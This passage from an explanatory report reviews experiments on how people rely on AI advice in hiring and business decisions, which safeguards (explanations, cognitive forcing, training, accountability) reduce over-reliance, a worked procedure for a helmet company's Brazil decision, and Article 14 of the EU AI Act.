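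Yet even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. They passed on the generic system's bias, but because they were biased the other way without AI, the experiment does not clearly show that AI made them more biased overall. They also favoured Germans without AI, and the fair system did not remove this bias.

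Before choosing, each professional said which characteristics they valued. Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality. These preferences influenced choices about as much with either system as without AI. This eases the worry that prejudiced people might use a fair AI's ratings as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. It also means that a fair system did not stop people from discriminating.

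Interviews with 13 of the participants suggested that the organisation was another source of bias. They saw themselves as representing their employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests before their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. If the helmet company's board says it wants a country manager who will "fit in" in Copenhagen, a recruiter who notices that the model gives Brazilian names lower scores may decide that those scores are just what the board asked for.

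EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The evidence supports this, although the professionals ignored the AI most of the time rather than blindly obeying it. Most of them would have earned more by always following it. However, the AI had learned from the results of these same applicants, so it would probably do less well with new ones.

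Several differences could explain why the American participants followed the AI much more closely than the European professionals did. The Americans were choosing between equally good applicants and had to read five résumés in four minutes. The Europeans had their own money at stake, saw clear differences between applicants, and had just written down their preferences. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

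### When people follow only the advice they like

The example with groups A and B assumes that reviewers follow the AI equally often whichever group it recommends. Suppose instead that they accept every recommendation of group A but only half of those of group B, and choose evenly between the groups when they don't follow the AI. Group A then wins all 90 pairs in which the AI recommends it and a quarter of the other ten, or 92.5 in total, so the final choices are more biased than the AI's recommendations.

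According to *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative advice about someone when that person belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's own experiment was more encouraging. They gave 260 people supposedly algorithmic scores for job applicants, and for some participants the scores were biased by ethnic background. When asked directly, about 60% of these participants said they had not noticed the bias. Even so, people changed the biased scores more often than the unbiased ones, perhaps because they could see that equally qualified applicants had different scores. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the minority were more likely to miss the bias.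 If a company relies on its staff to catch discrimination, the people whose decisions most need checking may therefore be the least likely to notice it.

### AI that makes hiring fairer

By the same logic, an AI that is less biased than the recruiters should make their decisions fairer. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated screening cut the gap between men's and women's interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with recruiters' manual screening. The algorithm did the screening itself, so the study is evidence about replacing human screening.

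Avery and colleagues' 2024 field experiment is closer to the situation of a manager with an AI adviser. In it, AI scores closed a gender gap in evaluators' assessments. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) explain in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* that hiding the applicants' names also closed the gap, but that the AI scores worked even with the names visible. A later field experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's.

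A biased AI can also be part of a fairer process. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a CV database for people to contact about a job, and can first look at a list of AI-recommended candidates. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances and anything lower means women are less likely to be chosen.

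| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list | 0.854 |

Recruiters who used the list reproduced part of its imbalance, with a ratio of 0.791 among the people they contacted from it. The ratio was 0.876 among the additional candidates they then found themselves. Seeing few women on the list may have prompted them to look for more, although the database hid names and photos.

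The recruiters decided when to use the AI, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the type of job could explain why the combination did better. The ratios also compare all the women and men with available CVs without matching them on qualifications, so they don't prove that either the AI or the recruiters treated equally qualified women worse.

AI can also affect hiring by changing who applies. In an online experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, people prepared job applications and decided whether to submit them to human evaluators, ChatGPT or a mixture of both. Using ChatGPT alone instead of only human evaluators reduced the share of women who applied by 4.6 percentage points and the share of men by 3.2 points. Women who disliked competition applied least often, although ChatGPT gave their applications the highest marks of any group. By contrast, Avery and colleagues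 found in 2024 that, for technology jobs, telling people an AI would assess them more than doubled women's share of the top applicants. If the helmet company checked its model only on the applications it received, it would not find out whether the prospect of AI assessment had put off the best person for the job in Brazil.

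## Which safeguards make people check AI advice

A company that relies on its staff to catch an AI's mistakes needs safeguards that make them reject wrong advice without also rejecting much of the right advice. Counting only the mistakes they accept doesn't show how much right advice they reject. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a warning frightens a user into rejecting every answer. She no longer over-relies on the AI, but she gets only 20 questions right, instead of the 80 she would have got by copying it.

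### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can spot an AI's bad reasons when it explains its answers. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Everyone who worked with it saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that supported its answer.

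People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Adding explanations gave 88%, and brought no significant gain in the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. This reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, so people were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With book reviews, explanations helped people somewhat when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise those mistakes without help.

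Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people skip an explanation when checking it takes as much effort as solving the problem. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, usually with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones. In those largest mazes, people also became more accurate overall, so they were not just rejecting more advice. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") did not help, because the words took a lot of effort to follow.

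Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the rest of such routes blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. A mistake may be harder to see in a language model's explanation. For example, a model that is wrong about Brazil can give the helmet manager five fluent reasons with no obvious error.

She can still ask for reasons that are quick to check. It would take her days to find out whether "Brazilian cyclists are becoming more safety-conscious", but only a minute to compare an import duty with the official customs table. Such checks won't settle the whole question, and Fok and Weld argue that most decisions can't be checked easily, whatever explanation the AI gives.

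### An experiment with opposing effects

Explanations may also affect the same person in two opposite ways. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (June 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers made the AI wrong half the time.

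Participants who found the AI's reasoning clear also tended to think the AI competent and to hold it responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people with similar attitudes, however, those who found the reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches. In the statistical model, the effect through the two attitudes was 0.43 and the protective effect was −0.26, so overall, clarity was associated with more harmful switches (0.17). Clarity was associated to the same extent with more helpful switches, from a wrong answer to a right one.

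This is weaker evidence than an experiment usually provides. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured clarity, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task. People who had often followed the AI may have rated it more highly for that reason. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.11) and helpful ones (0.04), and with 200 people either correlation could be due to chance.

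### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Doctors, for example, may have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of forcing in an online experiment with 199 people.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after recording their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows the results for picking the ingredient.

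| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. For the full decision, including the replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that recording an answer first works better than a short wait.

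Overall accuracy hardly changed because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, forcing also made people reject right advice. The table allows a rough estimate of how much. If people with explanations got a share *a* right when the AI was right, then

0.25 × 8% + 0.75a = 56%, so a = 72%.

The same calculation for forcing gives 67%. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost five when it was right. If the AI is wrong a share *w* of the time, the change in overall accuracy is

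19w − 5(1 − w)

points, which is positive only when *w* is above 5/24, or about 21%. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the same forcing would lower accuracy by almost four points. It would be worthwhile only if mistakes on the questions the AI gets wrong cost more than five times as much as other mistakes. That could be true of entering a new country, but it is unlikely for routine questions. The estimate is imprecise, and people might respond differently to a better AI.

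Participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but not as harder to use for the task, and they did not like or trust them significantly less. However, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses safeguards by staff satisfaction could end up with the least effective one.

Forcing most helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups clearly improved at picking the ingredient, and the gap between them was much smaller on that task. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy in either group.

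In a newer experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three plans contained a deliberate error, for example a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

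People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and rejected the fewest sound ones. But the difference in faulty plans accepted was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not the control group, and the differences in sound plans rejected could be due to chance. Doing both exercises was no better than identifying assumptions alone. The paper recommends the assumptions exercise but does not show that it works better than no exercise. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, accuracy was lower with the exercise than without it. The paper calls this consistent with the unadjusted results, which show the opposite, so one of the analyses may contain a mistake.

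### Displayed uncertainty

Showing one group the AI's confidence whenever it was low, as a warning, made no significant difference in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Raees and Papangelis also list displayed uncertainty among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance. They list cognitive forcing and second opinions as helpful, but cite only one or two studies for each.

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answers with its confidence scores did better than either people or the AI alone. But nobody saw the answers without the scores, so the scores may not have caused the improvement. The researchers had also corrected the scores, which originally did not match how often the AI was right.

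A chatbot's stated confidence may need the same correction, because Ibrahim and colleagues report that language models cannot reliably express uncertainty. This concern applies less to well-defined forecasts, where the best AI systems now match superforecasters. If a model's answer about Brazil comes with 80% confidence, the helmet manager needs to know how often its answers at that level have been right, and nobody has that record for market entry.

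### Training

Brief warnings have had mixed results. A warning reduced the inherited bias in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but consultants at Boston Consulting Group did worse after a training session that included one.

Training also needs a good test of whether it worked. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 16 AI literacy scales. Only three measured performance, while most asked people to rate their own skills. An employee may know that models invent facts and still miss an invented fact in her own work.

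Testing people on realistic tasks can also mislead, because the AI may do most of them well by itself. Peh and colleagues suggest a formula for this. Suppose the AI alone passes a share *c* of the tasks, and an employee has the skill to do a share *F* of them properly. If she submits the AI's answer whenever she lacks the skill, she passes

c + (1 − c)F

of the tasks. If *c* is 0.8, someone with no skill scores 80% and someone with an *F* of 0.5 scores 90%. If *c* is 0.1, they score 10% and 55%, so the difference between them is much easier to see. A company should therefore test its training mainly on tasks the AI gets wrong. It should include some the AI gets right as well, to find out whether trained staff have started rejecting good advice.

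### Accountability

People think more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision, according to a review by Lerner and Tetlock that Matschak and colleagues cite. The car experiment fits this idea, because people who held the AI more responsible made more harmful switches, although they may have held it responsible because they had switched. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and making them justify any change of mind after seeing the AI's answer, but they tested neither safeguard.

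Accountability can also increase over-reliance if managers penalise people for departing from the AI's advice, as they did in the bonus experiment by Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam. Requiring a justification only from people who accept the advice would push them towards rejecting good advice. Asking for the same short justification in both cases seems fairer, though this is an inference, not a tested result.

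### A model that argues the opposite case

Another option is to have the AI present evidence against its own answer. Bansal and colleagues tested a simple version in which the AI highlighted evidence for its two most likely answers, such as the most positive and the most negative words in a review. When the AI's confidence was low, people who saw both sides agreed with it less often than people who saw only the evidence for its answer. But they were not significantly more accurate overall. Showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was low did no better.

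One reason may be that doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. Similarly, the disagreeable chatbots that Rathje and colleagues tested made people less certain, but not necessarily more accurate. Opposing arguments are probably most useful when they contain facts the user can check.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the helmet manager has to choose between selling through a Brazilian distributor next spring and waiting a year. The following procedure combines the more promising safeguards.

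| Step | What she does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent estimate | Writes down her sales forecast and preferred option before opening the model | Tested, with mixed results |
| 2. Separate cases | Asks for the best case for each option in a new chat | Reasoned from related experiments |
| 3. Reversed order | Asks for a recommendation twice, with the options in a different order | Tested on models, but not on people's decisions |
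| 4. Contrary evidence | Looks for facts that would count against her favourite | Reasoned, with weak support from a related test |
| 5. Discussion | Talks to colleagues who have not seen the output | Discussion tested; hiding the output only reasoned |
| 6. Forecast log | Records her predictions and scores them later | Reasoned |

Step 1 has some support beyond the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people decided better when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding alone. But answering first is not a reliable defence. Everyone in the car experiment did so and still dropped an average of one right answer each. The written estimate also lets the manager see how far the model has moved her. She should keep it out of her prompts, or the model may base its own figure on it.

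In step 2, she asks one chat for the strongest case for the distributor and another for the strongest case for waiting, without revealing which she prefers. Both cases will probably sound convincing, so she should compare the facts they depend on rather than how well they read. She shouldn't ask for equal numbers of pros and cons, because that could make a bad option look balanced.

Step 3 takes about a minute. If the model recommends whichever option comes first, she should treat that as no recommendation. If it gives the same answer both times, she has ruled out only a bias toward the order of the options, which newer models may no longer have.

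Suppose that by step 4 she favours the distributor. She lists what must be true for that plan to work: the distributor is solvent, the helmet will pass Brazil's new safety standard, and delivery riders will pay 300 kroner. Next to each, she writes what finding would change her mind. She then checks the distributor's accounts, asks the Brazilian regulator and has someone interview riders. The model can suggest what to look for, but asking it to verify its own claims would be a poor check.

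For step 5, two colleagues write their own forecasts before the meeting. Peer discussion improved forecasts in the Nvidia experiment, though that experiment covered only one share price. If the colleagues read the model's output first, they might all repeat the same mistake, since working in pairs did not protect Skitka's crews from such errors.

In step 6, she should include predictions that she can score whatever the company decides. "We will sell 20,000 helmets in the first year" can't be scored if the company stays out. A better prediction is "There is a 30% chance that Brazil will raise its import duty on helmets by the end of next year." If the duty does not rise, her Brier score is 0.3² × 100 = 9, and if the model said 60%, its score is 36. One result proves nothing, but after several dozen she could start to see whether her changes to the model's forecasts help. Bonuses and immediate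 feedback helped people in the puzzle experiments, but her feedback will come much more slowly.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. The steps could also interfere with each other, since people who did both exercises in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues did no better than those who did one. Six steps are reasonable for a decision that will commit the company for years, but for everyday questions the lost time would usually outweigh the harm from mistakes.

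### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to act on.

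The article does not set a maximum rate of over-reliance or require proof that overseers catch errors. Awareness may not be enough, since a warning about discrimination made little difference to the recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany.

High-risk systems fall into two main groups. One is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery. The other is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and managing workers, individuals' credit scores, access to education and public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. Some systems on the list are exempt if they only do minor preparatory work, but not if they profile people.

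These rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because the dates have already changed once, a company should check the current legal text before planning around them.

Most strategic advice falls outside Article 14 because the Act classifies systems by their threat to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not by how much money a company could lose. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include entering Brazil, buying a competitor, setting the price of a helmet or writing scenarios. A model that recommends closing a factory would normally be outside the rules too, but a system used to decide which of the factory's workers to dismiss would be covered.

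The helmet company could therefore face different rules for two decisions about Brazil, even if it used the same chatbot for both. Article 14 would not apply if the company asked whether to enter the market, but it probably would if the company used the chatbot to rank applicants for country manager. Using a general chatbot to rank applicants could also give the company the legal duties of a provider.
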